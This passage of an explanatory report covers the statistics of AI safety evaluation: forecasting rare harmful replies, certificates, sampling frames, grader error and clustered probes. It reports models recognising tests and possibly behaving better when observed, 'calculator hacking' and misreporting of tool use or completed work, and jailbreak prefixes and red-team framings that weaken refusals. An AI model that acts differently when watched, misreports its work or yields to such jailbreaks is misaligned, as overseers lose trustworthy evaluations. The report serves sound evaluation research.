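The forecast of the highest elicitation probability was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. For forecasts that used 900 requests to predict the result for 90,000, the share was 86%. Some misses were large, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared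 with 34% for the Gumbel method. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

These figures are for the probability of one fixed harmful reply, which takes little compute to calculate but misses every other wording of the same information. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 requests and looked for a telling keyword anywhere in the reply. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. They also used the method to forecast how often different system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, and the errors were again small in most cases. The researchers acknowledge that multiple-choice answers may be a poor guide to how a model acts in open-ended work.

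The forecast depends on its assumption about the tail, which stands in for the prompts that nobody tested. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 contains an odd phrase that reliably switches off the model's safeguards, and no other prompt comes close to doing so. A sample of 1,000 would most likely miss the phrase, and the ten highest scores would give no hint of it, so the forecast could be far too low. The rule of three would still hold, because 1 in 50,000 is well below its limit of 0.3%. The forecast is much more informative than that limit, but it needs more than the original premises and could be wrong without any warning in the data. Nazeri and colleagues object that the method comes with no guarantee of accuracy, and Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work. Their method also assumes that the prompts tested and those in use come from the same distribution. Their largest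 forecasts covered three orders of magnitude, and a product with billions of requests a day would need several more.

### Estimating rare replies to a single prompt

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second source of chance, the randomness in the model's replies, with importance sampling. The method samples replies from an unsafe version of the model, which misbehaves more often, and weights each reply to correct for how much more likely the unsafe version was to produce it. On a set of harmful requests called StrongREJECT, 1,000 such samples per request mostly gave the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary samples. This tenfold reduction is useful, but it does not by itself make a one-in-a-billion reply easy to find.

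Nazeri and colleagues wanted a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply to a fixed prompt. A sample with no harmful replies can't provide one, because the true probability could be zero. Their algorithm searches the tree of possible replies, following the branches that look most likely to turn harmful, and adds up the model's probabilities for the harmful replies it finds. Any harmful replies it misses would only increase the total, so the bound holds with certainty and needs no confidence level. The method requires access to the model's internals and depends on the rule that labels a reply as harmful, which in three of their four experiments was a short list of keywords.

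With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful replies, and the Clopper–Pearson upper limits ranged from about 4% to 28%. The search usually gave a lower bound above zero, but the highest was about 1 in 750,000. The frequency of harmful replies therefore remained almost unknown, though the search showed that they were possible, which matters to a developer who wants to train them away.

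### Certifying a distribution of prompts

Several research groups now apply Clopper–Pearson limits to whole distributions of prompts and call the result a certificate. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) certifies how often a model treats demographic groups alike. Each trial uses a set of prompts that differ only in the group mentioned. A program adds the same random prefix to every prompt in the set, and a bias detector classifies the model's replies, taken together, as biased or unbiased. The program repeats this with independently drawn prefixes and computes the interval from the number of unbiased sets. Each set counts as one probe, so the similarity of the prompts within it does not violate the independence assumption.

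The prefixes come from three distributions: random strings of tokens, mixtures of known jailbreaks (texts written to bypass a model's safety training), and small perturbations of a jailbreak in the numerical form the model reads. Several prefixes from the last two distributions readily produced biased replies from leading models, and larger models were not consistently fairer.

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) generalises the approach with a programming language for describing prompt distributions. The user represents a scenario as a network of linked concepts, and the program draws random parts of the network and turns them into prompts. In one test, the prompts described driving situations in which a car turns right in the rain. The certified probability that Qwen-VL, a model that processes images as well as text, would respond incorrectly or unsafely was at least 90%. In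 another test, Qwen-3 (4B) had at least a 24% chance, with 95% confidence, of revealing private email information under a distribution of adversarial prompts.

Both results are lower bounds on the failure rate. They are more damning than a list of bad examples because they show that failure is common under the stated distribution. They would not carry over to a distribution with different weather or different attacks.

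Even a very good certificate only limits how often a random draw from the distribution fails. A particular input may still fail every time. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues say this about their own certificates, including those that use jailbreaks. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and the evaluator adds random prefixes of ten tokens, which gives 10⁵⁰ possible prefixes. If a trillion of them always broke the model's safeguards, a random draw would hit one with probability 10⁻³⁸, so no feasible number of random probes would find one. An attacker who found one by deliberate search could use it repeatedly.

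No number of clean random draws can rule out such an input, since 1 − *δ*^(1/*n*) shrinks as *n* grows but never reaches zero. A claim about the worst input requires either checking every input, which is possible only for a small population, or a mathematical proof about the network itself. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues argue that existing proof methods do not scale to modern language models and need access that companies do not give, so they regard statistical certificates as the strongest guarantee available in practice. They may be right, but a developer worried about attackers still needs people or programs that search for bad inputs. A successful search proves that such an input exists, though it does not estimate how often ordinary users would encounter it.

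## Which population the bound speaks about

The bounds in the last two sections limit the distance between *p̂* and the pass rate on the distribution the probes were drawn from. If that distribution differs from the population named in the evaluator's report, premise 1 fails. Her arithmetic is still correct, but the bound applies to a different population. A reader has to know where the 1,000 fraud requests came from to know which population her lower limit of 96.0% applies to.

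### Where the probes come from

**Logged use.** Suppose the developer lets the evaluator pick 1,000 fraud requests at random from last month's conversations. The bound then applies to all the fraud requests in those conversations, which statisticians call the sampling frame. The frame is usually narrower than actual use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues sampled ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often OpenAI's new models would misbehave. They included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out temporary chats, employees, enterprise customers, API traffic and any conversation with an attached file. Sampling more conversations from this frame would not extend the bound to requests with attachments.

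The evaluator could also have a program fill in a template, or have a language model write the requests, as Jones and colleagues did in their forecasting experiments. These requests are true random draws, and anyone with the same generator can make more. The bound then covers the generator's output. If the generator writes only polite, grammatical requests and fraudsters do not, the bound does not account for the difference.

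When an expert such as a former fraud investigator writes the probes, they are not a random draw from any stated population, because nobody can state the probability that she would have written a particular request. A margin around the pass rate then describes, at most, the randomness in the assistant's replies to those requests. Her probes may still be a better way to find failures than any generator's.

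Probes chosen for difficulty can be a poor guide to ordinary use. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, for example, come from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which the rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. The Challenging Prompts predicted the direction of the change in seven cases, about as well as chance, while a random sample of conversations predicted it in 12. The sample of cases is small, but both sets of prompts came from the same product, so deliberate selection plausibly explains the difference.

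### Drawing from a fixed bank

Many evaluators keep a fixed bank of probes and test on part of it. Suppose the bank holds 5,000 fraud requests and the evaluator draws 1,000 of them without replacement, so that no request comes up twice. The draws are not quite independent, because each one changes what is left. Hoeffding proved that his inequality holds anyway, and Robert Serfling sharpened it in 1974. For *n* draws from a bank of *B* probes whose overall pass rate is *p*(bank),

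P(|*p̂* − *p*(bank)| ≥ *ε*) ≤ 2 exp(−2*nε*² / (1 − (*n* − 1)/*B*))

With these numbers, the two-sided margin at 95% confidence falls from 4.3 points to 3.8. As *n* approaches *B*, the margin falls almost to zero, since there is little left to be uncertain about. (Serfling's correction assumes that each probe has a fixed score. If the replies are partly random, some chance error remains even after she has tested the whole bank.)

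The evaluator can extend the bound to fraud requests outside the bank only if the bank is itself a random sample from the population of such requests. A second Hoeffding margin, calculated from the size of the bank, then limits the distance between the bank's pass rate and the population's. For 5,000 requests this margin is 1.9 points, and running the same bank again does not reduce it. If she tests only 1,000 of the 5,000 and allows each step an error probability of 2.5%, the two margins add up to 6.3 points.

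For a single test she can avoid this sum. A random part of a random sample is also a random sample of the population, so the ordinary margin of 4.3 points applies. The second margin matters more to someone who uses one bank month after month, because a bank that is unrepresentative by chance shifts every result in the same direction. If experts assembled the bank instead of drawing it at random, no second margin is available and the claim can cover only the bank.

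AI agents often choose outside tools, such as unit converters, by their written descriptions, so an attacker can copy a trusted tool's description and return different answers. To detect this, *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records the trusted tool's responses to a bank of up to 512 inputs. It later sends a random selection of those inputs to the tool now on offer and compares the answers. ProbeID builds the bank systematically from the tool's list of permitted inputs, including extreme values, so the bank is not a random sample of the requests that agents make.

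The researchers tried this on ten replaced tools. For eight of them, at least one input in the tool's bank exposed the change. A check for exact equality accepted these eight replacements 15.4% of the time with eight inputs, 0.6% with 32, and never with 64 or more. The other two replacements gave the right answer to every input in their banks, so they passed at every sample size. One of these tools worked on stored arrays of numbers, and every input in its bank referred to an array that nobody had created. The other had only seven inputs in its bank.

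Without any check, an AI agent received wrong values from replaced tools in 15 of 16 tasks. A check that used each tool's whole bank reduced this to nine tasks. All the remaining wrong values came from the two tools whose banks did not cover the change.

### Carrying a pass rate to another population

An evaluator who can sample from only one population may still know something about how it differs from another. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of inputs. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that share no inputs. The pass rates of a fixed system on the two populations satisfy

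|*p*(use) − *p*(probes)| ≤ TV

To see why, let *s*(*x*) be the probability that the system passes input *x*. Each population's pass rate is the average of *s*(*x*) over that population, so the difference between the pass rates is the sum, over all inputs, of *s*(*x*) times the difference between the probabilities of *x* in the two populations. Since *s*(*x*) lies between 0 and 1, this sum is largest, and equals TV, when the system passes every input that is more common in one population and fails all the others.

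With probability at least 1 − *δ*, *p̂* is therefore within *ε* + TV of the pass rate in use. Adding probes reduces *ε* but does not change TV.

The inequality has to hold even for the worst possible system, so it is often too weak to help. In the earlier example of English-only probes, the total variation distance is at least 50 points, because half of the real requests are in other languages, yet the actual error was only 3.5 points. When two populations differ only in how often some context occurs, the exact error is the change in the context's share multiplied by the difference in pass rates inside and outside it. Here that is 50% of seven points, or 3.5 points. To use this formula, the evaluator has to know the assistant's pass rate in other languages, which means testing it in those languages.

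### Contexts that are rare in tests and common in use

Suppose the assistant always complies with fraud requests that come at the end of a long, friendly conversation and refuses all others. Such conversations make up 0.1% of the population from which the evaluator draws her probes, but 10% of actual use. The pass rate is therefore 99.9% on her population and 90% in use.

The chance that a sample of 1,000 probes contains no such conversation is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. She would then see no failures and, using the limit from the previous section, report a failure rate below 0.3%. That is true of her population, but the failure rate in use is more than 30 times that limit. If she draws one such conversation, she reports a failure rate of 0.1%, which is also far below the rate in use. A larger sample would tend to bring her estimate closer to 0.1%.

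A larger sample at least makes her more likely to see the problem. By the rule of three, about 3,000 random probes have a 95% chance of including at least one from a context that makes up 0.1% of the population sampled. This helps only if somebody reads the failed conversation and works out what caused the failure.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves a lower bound on the error of any estimate made from random probes. The proof compares a safe system with one that misbehaves only in a particular context. If no probe falls in that context, the two give the same results, so no method can tell them apart. For at least one of the two systems, the average error is at least

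¼ × (share in use) × (difference in failure rates) × (1 − share in tests)ⁿ

In our example the bound is only 0.9 percentage points, much less than the ordinary pass rate's error of 9.9 points. The theorem allows for an evaluator who already knows which two systems are possible and how common the context is in use, and who could therefore identify the system from a single failure. With 10,000 probes the bound is practically zero, while an evaluator who has never thought of long conversations is still wrong by 9.9 points.

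Another of Srivastava's bounds covers evaluators who choose each probe based on earlier replies. The proof places the bad inputs at random, so no strategy for choosing probes does better than chance. But bad inputs placed this way make up, on average, the same share of use as of testing, which excludes the jump from 0.1% to 10%. At a share of 0.1%, the bound falls to zero after 1,000 queries. The bound gives little reason to doubt that an imaginative tester can do better than random sampling, since contexts such as long conversations have a meaning that people can guess at.

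If the evaluator knows about the context and can recognise it, she can correct her estimate by giving each long conversation in her sample a weight of 100 and every other probe a weight of about 0.9. The few heavily weighted probes make the estimate erratic, so she may need about 11 times as many probes for the same precision. Drawing a tenth of her probes from long conversations instead would require far fewer probes.

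Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, study this kind of reweighting when an evaluator wants pass rates for many populations at once. If a single sampling distribution covers all the populations reasonably well, the number of probes needed depends mainly on how well it covers them, and grows only with the logarithm of the number of populations. If the populations have nothing in common, as twenty languages might, the evaluator may need separate probes for each one. In the worst case, the number of probes is proportional to the number of populations, whatever method she uses. These results concern average performance.

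Wu and colleagues also prove that counting the failing inputs is harder than estimating the pass rate. Their proof compares a system that never fails with one that fails on a single unbroken run of inputs, starting at a random place. Suppose an input consists of 40 binary digits, which gives about 1.1 trillion possible inputs. An evaluator who makes a million queries has at most a one-in-four chance of hitting a run of about 275,000 failing inputs. She therefore cannot count the failing inputs to within 137,000 with even two-thirds reliability, however she chooses her queries. These failures barely change the pass rate, because they make up only one input in four million. The theorem requires that the failures could be anywhere among the inputs. Wu and colleagues give a counterexample in which any faulty system is wrong on exactly half of the inputs, so a few random probes expose it.

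### Errors by the grader

Premise 1 also requires the score to measure the intended behaviour. Suppose the assistant's true pass rate is 90%, and a language model grades the replies. It wrongly passes 30% of the failures and wrongly fails 1% of the good replies. The expected measured rate is

0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.921

With enough probes, the evaluator will get 92.1% almost exactly, and a Hoeffding margin around it will exclude the true value.

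With the same grader, an assistant with a true pass rate of 99% would score only 98.3%. The nine-point difference between the two assistants would be measured as 6.2 points, so grading errors can also hide part of an improvement.

If *a* is the share of good replies that the grader fails, and *b* is the share of failures that it passes, the evaluator can recover the true rate from the expected measured rate *r*:

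*p* = (*r* − *b*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

In this example, the correction gives (0.921 − 0.30) / 0.69 = 90%. Srivastava derives the same correction for a detector that looks for a hidden state inside a model. Dividing by 0.69 also increases the margin for chance error, from 4.3 points to 6.2 with 1,000 probes, even if the evaluator knows *a* and *b* exactly, so restoring the original precision takes about twice as many probes.

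She has to estimate both error rates by having people check a random sample of the graded replies. *b* is harder to estimate because failures are scarce. A thousand checked replies would contain about 100 true failures, which gives a Hoeffding margin of nearly 14 points on *b*. If *b* is between 20% and 40%, the corrected pass rate is between 88.3% and 91.3%. She must also estimate the error rates on the same system and population as the test, because a grader that is accurate on blunt refusals may be less accurate on evasive ones.

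Good replies that the grader marks as failures matter most when true failures are very rare. If a system misbehaves once in 100,000 replies and the grader wrongly flags one good reply in 1,000, the measured failure rate is about 100 times the true rate.

### Systems that can recognise a test

Probes that match real requests in topic, language and length can still contain clues that they are a test. If the system detects these clues and behaves better as a result, its pass rate will be higher on the probes than in use. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, studied this problem with OpenAI in 2025. OpenAI has since reported that awareness of being tested has influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

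In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found that current models can often recognise a test. They gave 12 models a mixture of 413 test transcripts and 333 transcripts of real use, and asked which were which. Each model's result is the probability that it gives a random test transcript a higher "test" score than a random transcript of real use, so guessing would give 0.5. The results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family did best.

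Such figures depend partly on which model's conversations are used to represent real use. When six models scored one another's conversations on how test-like they seemed, the model that produced a conversation accounted for 11% of the variation in the scores. Every judge rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like.

A model that recognises a test does not necessarily act differently. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had a "compliance gap" above 1%. This gap is the difference between a model's compliance when it believes its developers are observing it and its compliance when it does not (Shin's measure of the same name is unrelated). The paper also cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' remarks about being tested had only a limited effect on their behaviour. However,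 *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model remarked on being tested too often for the results to be reliable. The size of the effect probably varies between models and between tests, so an evaluator cannot infer it from how well a model recognises a test.

Williams and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to classify its own conversations as tests or real use. In each of six groups of traditional evaluations, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of conversations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The total variation distance between those tests and real use is therefore at least 93 points. A model that passed every probe could fail more than nine times out of ten in real use without violating the transfer inequality. Nobody has shown that GPT-5.2 behaves this way, but statistics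 alone could not rule it out, however many of these probes it passed.

### Probes taken from real conversations

The most direct remedy is to build the probes from real use, as the OpenAI study set out to do. Williams and colleagues picked random user messages from recent conversations with an older model, kept each conversation up to that point, and had the new model write the next reply. Graders checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies served as a forecast. After the release, the researchers applied the same graders to real traffic and compared the rates. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in all.

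These probes looked much more like real use. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.12% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.38% of the real ones. This removes the most obvious clues, though two populations can differ in ways that one detector misses. The comparison was also favourable because GPT-5.2 had also written the earlier replies in these conversations, whereas a new model normally continues a conversation that its predecessor began. Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model's style persisted even after another model had rewritten the last nine messages.

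The simulation's forecasts followed the real rates fairly well, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across three releases. But for GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's did about as well overall. The simulation was better in 11 of the 20 categories, and its advantage came mainly from categories where the rate changed substantially.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause, they had GPT-5.4 continue its own real conversations. They concluded that this error, like most of the other large ones, came mainly from differences between the test setup and the live product. If the setup had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error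 would have been a factor of about 2.5. An evaluator can therefore randomly sample real requests and still test the wrong population, because the tools and settings around the model are part of the input.

Matching the setup is harder for agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls in a single task. In a separate experiment on coding sessions by OpenAI employees, a language model simulated the tools' responses. It had access to the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services. A judge model was shown a real and a simulated session and asked to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. When the simulator lacked those resources, the judge picked the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. The researchers had improved the simulator's instructions by testing it against such a judge,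 so a different judge might detect the simulated sessions more often.

Some problems remain even with a perfect setup. Last month's conversations may not resemble next month's, especially if the new model can do things that people never asked of the old one. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Comparing the forecast with real traffic cannot reveal every grading error, because the same graders produced both rates. If they missed half of the deceptive replies in each, the forecast would still look accurate.

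Outside evaluators also lack access to the logs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried a public substitute, WildChat, which contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication in return for free access to a chatbot. They took a random sample of about 100,000, had five OpenAI models write new final replies, and compared the rates of misbehaviour with OpenAI's private figures. They found that 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of those figures. That is accurate enough to separate common failures from very rare ones, but far too imprecise to certify a particular rate.

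The errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools or misreporting what the model had completed. WildChat contains few conversations of that sort. About two-thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

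## Independence between probes

The evaluator can have less evidence than the number of probes suggests, even if every probe comes from the right population. Premise 2 requires independent draws, but the probes may be about the same thing.

Suppose 30% of fraud requests ask for help with fake invoices. If the evaluator draws 1,000 requests independently, about 300 of them will be about invoices, and some may be almost identical. An assistant with a weakness for fake invoices will fail many of these. These failures don't distort the estimate, because the assistant fails about the same share of real requests. The number of invoice requests in the sample will typically differ from 300 by about 14, and Hoeffding's margin already accounts for that variation.

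Now suppose she draws only 50 requests and has a language model write 20 paraphrases of each. She again has 1,000 probes, with 300 about invoices on average, but each draw now determines the topic of 20 probes. The number of invoice probes will typically differ from 300 by about 65. A reader might not be able to tell the two lists of probes apart without knowing how she made them.

### Fifty templates with twenty paraphrases each

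Statisticians call such groups clusters. The intra-cluster correlation, *ρ*, measures how similar the scores within a cluster are. It is 1 if all paraphrases of a template pass or fail together, and 0 if their scores are no more alike than those of any two probes. For an assistant that passes 97% of probes, a correlation of 0.5 means that when it fails one paraphrase, it has about a 51% chance of failing another from the same template, instead of the usual 3%.

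The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances plus a covariance for every pair of scores that are correlated. If each cluster has *m* probes, each probe has *m* − 1 companions, and each companion adds *ρ* times the variance of a single score. Therefore

Var(*p̂*) = (*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) × (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

The last factor is the design effect. With 20 paraphrases per template and a correlation of 0.5, it is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5. The typical chance error grows by a factor of √10.5, from about 0.5 percentage points to 1.7. About 95 independent probes (1,000 divided by 10.5) would give the same variance, so the effective sample size is 95.

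The effective sample size can't stand in for the number of independent probes in Hoeffding's inequality, so the one-sided margin of 12.5 points at 95% confidence that we would get by using 95 isn't guaranteed. The effective sample size describes only the variance, while Hoeffding's proof needs a limit on the expected exponential of the error, which also depends on rare, large errors. Suppose an assistant passes half of its probes, but in one test run in a hundred a software fault marks all 1,000 replies as passes. The correlation between scores is only about 0.01, but because all 1,000 probes form a single cluster, the design effect is 10.9 and the effective sample size is 92. The test overstates the expected pass rate by at least 49 points in one run in a hundred, whereas Hoeffding's inequality with 92 independent probes would put the probability of such an error at less than one in a billion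 billion.

The evaluator can get a valid guarantee by treating each template's average as a single score. Each average lies between 0 and 1, and she drew the templates independently, so Hoeffding's inequality applies with *n* = 50. The margin grows from 3.9 points to 17.3, so she can report a refusal rate of at least 79.7%. She doesn't need to know *ρ*, because the bound holds even if all the paraphrases of a template pass or fail together. Applying the Chernoff bound with relative entropy to the 50 averages raises her lower limit to 87.2%, compared with 95.5% for 1,000 independent probes.

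Clusters of unequal size need more care. If the sizes are fixed in advance and have nothing to do with how hard the templates are, she can replace the 50 in Hoeffding's inequality with

1 / (sum of the squares of the clusters' shares of the probes)

If one template supplies 500 of her probes and the rest come equally from the other 49, this formula gives only 3.9, and the margin is 62 points.

### Clustered standard errors

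For the standard error, which describes the typical chance error, Miller recommends a correction that social scientists have long used for grouped data. If *s*ᵢ is the score on probe *i*, the clustered standard error is the square root of

SE² + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*s*ᵢ − *p̂*)(*s*ⱼ − *p̂*)

SE is the ordinary standard error, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different probes in the same cluster. If two probes both pass or both fail, their product is positive and the error grows. If scores within clusters are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

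Miller computed both errors for Anthropic's models on three public tests. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM contains 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The last column below shows the effective sample size, which is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error | Effective sample size |
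|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

RACE-H therefore provides more evidence than DROP, although it has little more than a third as many questions. For DROP, the ratio implies a correlation of roughly 0.5 within passages if we ignore differences in their size, so the figure in the template example is realistic. Miller concluded that Meta's published error bars for its Llama 3 models were probably too narrow on reading-comprehension tests.

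The correction relies on the central limit theorem, so it needs a large number of clusters. Bowyer and colleagues tested it on simulated data in which each task had its own pass rate, scattered around an overall rate. In small samples, the intervals contained the true overall rate less often than they should have, with or without the correction. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters reached the stated coverage at every sample size. That model had the advantage of assuming the same process that generated the data, but Bowyer and colleagues report that Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the standard ones when the assumptions were somewhat wrong. The clustered standard error, like the ordinary one, is zero if every probe passes.

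Official guidance on these questions is still incomplete. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, excludes from its scope the interpretation of results and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). NIST has covered the statistics in more detail, mainly for the special case of clusters made up of repeated answers to one question.

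### Several answers to the same probe

Suppose the evaluator has only 100 independently drawn probes and sends each one to the assistant ten times, which gives her 1,000 scores in 100 clusters. If the assistant always passes or always fails a given probe, the nine extra scores repeat the first, and she still has 100 pieces of evidence. Hoeffding's inequality applied to the 100 per-probe averages gives a one-sided margin of 12.2 points.

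How much the repeats help depends on where the variation comes from. Let *s*(*x*) again be the probability that the system passes probe *x*. With *n* probes and *K* independent answers to each,

Var(*p̂*) = (Var(*s*(*x*)) + E[*s*(*x*)(1 − *s*(*x*))] / *K*) / *n*

The variance of the estimate comes partly from differences between probes, some of which are harder than others, and partly from differences between answers to the same probe. Collecting more answers per probe reduces only the second part, while adding more probes reduces both.

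Miller works out the case in which *s*(*x*) is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance between probes is then 1/12, and the average variance between answers to the same probe is 1/6. Compared with one answer per probe, two answers cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds. Under the same assumption, ten answers to each of 100 probes give a standard error of 3.2 points, and one answer to each of 1,000 probes gives 1.6. New probes are therefore a better use of a fixed number of answers than repeated ones, unless writing or setting up a probe takes much more time or money than running it.

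Keller and colleagues estimated the two kinds of variation from the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. They used generalized linear mixed models, a form of regression that can estimate how difficult each question is. The language models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on a set of logic puzzles. The models' results on any one table problem were more consistent, but the table problems differed more from one another. Repeated answers would therefore help more with the logic puzzles, and new questions would help more with the tables. The regression usually gives narrower intervals than simple averages but requires more assumptions about the data.

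If an evaluator makes a claim only about her 100 fixed probes, their selection adds no randomness, and all 1,000 answers, including the repeats, are independent of one another. The probability of passing differs between probes, but Hoeffding's inequality still holds as long as the claim concerns the average of those probabilities. Her margin is again 3.9 points, for what NIST calls benchmark accuracy. The same answers give a margin of 12.2 points if her claim extends beyond these probes, so she has good reason to state which claim she is making.

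Evaluators sometimes try to remove the randomness in a model's replies by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses its words. Miller advises against this. Suppose a model takes a true-or-false test, and its probability of answering correctly is spread evenly across the questions from one-third to 1, so its true average score is 67%. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so it correctly answers every question where that probability is above one-half, and its score rises to 75%. Lowering the temperature has removed some noise, but the evaluator is now testing a different system. It is therefore reasonable only if people will use the system at that setting.

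### Certificates for a population of tasks

An average over clusters can hide a cluster on which the system fails badly. If the assistant refuses every request except those from one template out of 50, its measured pass rate is 98%, even though it never refuses the kind of fraud that template describes. For some purposes, the evaluator would rather know how many kinds of task the system handles acceptably.

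Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose a certificate for this in *Alignment via Generalization* (2026). They imagine a population of requirements, which they call "proxies" and this report calls "tasks". Each task has its own distribution of examples, scoring rule and maximum acceptable failure rate. The evaluator draws tasks at random, then draws fresh examples within each one. She accepts the system only if, on every sampled task, its measured failure rate is within that task's limit.

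Call a task bad if the system's true failure rate on it exceeds the limit by more than five points. Suppose she wants to show that no more than 5% of tasks are bad, with an error probability of 5%. The calculation has two steps:

1. With *k* examples, the measured failure rate on a bad task falls within the limit with probability at most exp(−2*k* × 0.05²), by Hoeffding's inequality. This is at most one-half when *k* is at least ln 2 / (2 × 0.05²), which rounds up to 139. The test therefore catches a bad task at least half the time.
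2. If more than 5% of tasks are bad, each draw has more than a 2.5% chance of producing a bad task that the test then catches. The probability that 120 independent draws all pass is below 0.975¹²⁰, or 4.8%.

Testing 120 tasks with 139 examples each is enough, for a total of 16,680 examples. Misjudging an individual bad task half the time is acceptable because the tasks together expose an unreliable system.

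More examples per task cannot replace more tasks. Even if an evaluator knew the exact failure rate on each sampled task, she would need to sample 59 tasks and find no bad ones to conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of all tasks are bad. With 58 tasks, she would miss the bad ones more than 5% of the time if they made up 5% of the population. Lowering the permitted share of bad tasks from 5% to 1% takes about five times as many tasks. As in the rule of three, the number needed grows in inverse proportion to the permitted share, provided the sample contains no bad tasks. If she wants to estimate how much worse the system does on the whole population than on its training tasks, whatever the result, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that the number of tasks must grow with the inverse square of the margin of error.

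The certificate is hard to earn, even for good systems. Suppose every task allows a failure rate of 10% and the system's true rate is 5% on all of them. The system has about a 1% chance of failing more than 10% of the 139 examples in a given task, so it passes all 120 tasks only about 30% of the time. With a true rate of 3%, it would pass about 99% of the time. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that a system is bad. An accepted system may also fail completely on up to 5% of tasks.

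The tasks must be drawn independently from a stated population, which is harder to arrange for tasks than for single prompts. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could generate them, but warn that many near-duplicate tasks may miss important requirements. A fixed generator that uses fresh randomness for each task meets the theorem's conditions. A generator that adapts its tasks to the system's failures may find more problems, but their analysis does not cover it.

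### Probes chosen in light of earlier answers

Red-teamers work this way as a matter of course. They try a request, read the reply and use it to decide what to try next. Their probes are not independent draws from any population. (The system stays fixed throughout; the next section covers developers who change it in response to the results.)

A version of Hoeffding's inequality still holds. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that the system passes the *i*th probe, given which probe the tester chose and everything that happened before. The score *Xᵢ* is 1 or 0, and its expected value at that moment is *p*ᵢ, so the difference *Xᵢ* − *p*ᵢ has an expected value of zero whatever the earlier results were. A running total of such differences is called a martingale. For a number of probes fixed in advance,

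P(*p̂* − (*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ)/*n* ≥ *ε*) ≤ exp(−2*nε*²)

This is the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality. Hoeffding pointed out in 1963 that slight changes to his proof would give such a result, and Kazuoki Azuma published a version in 1967. The original proof used independence to split the expected exponential into *n* factors. Here we bound the factors one at a time, starting with the last. Given the first *n* − 1 results, the expected value of the last factor is at most exp(*λ*²/8) by Hoeffding's lemma. We replace the factor with this bound, then do the same for the one before it, until none are left. The rest of the proof does not change.

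The bound now describes how close the measured rate is to the average pass probability of the probes the tester happened to ask, and this average may be far from *p*. Suppose the assistant refuses 97% of ordinary fraud requests. A red-teamer spends 100 attempts on such requests, finds a framing that the assistant refuses only half the time, and uses it for the remaining 900. The average pass probability is 54.7%. With 1,000 attempts, the measured rate will probably be within a few points of that, and it gives almost no information about the 97%. A second red-teamer who never thinks of the framing might measure 96%, and both results would satisfy the inequality.

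If the system always gives the same reply to the same input, each *p*ᵢ is 0 or 1. The average pass probability then equals the measured rate exactly, so there is no chance error for the inequality to bound.

The inequality also holds when the evaluator sends all her requests in one long conversation. Each *p*ᵢ then depends on the conversation so far, and her result describes the assistant in the states it reached during that conversation. To learn how the assistant handles requests that open a conversation, she has to start a new one for each probe.

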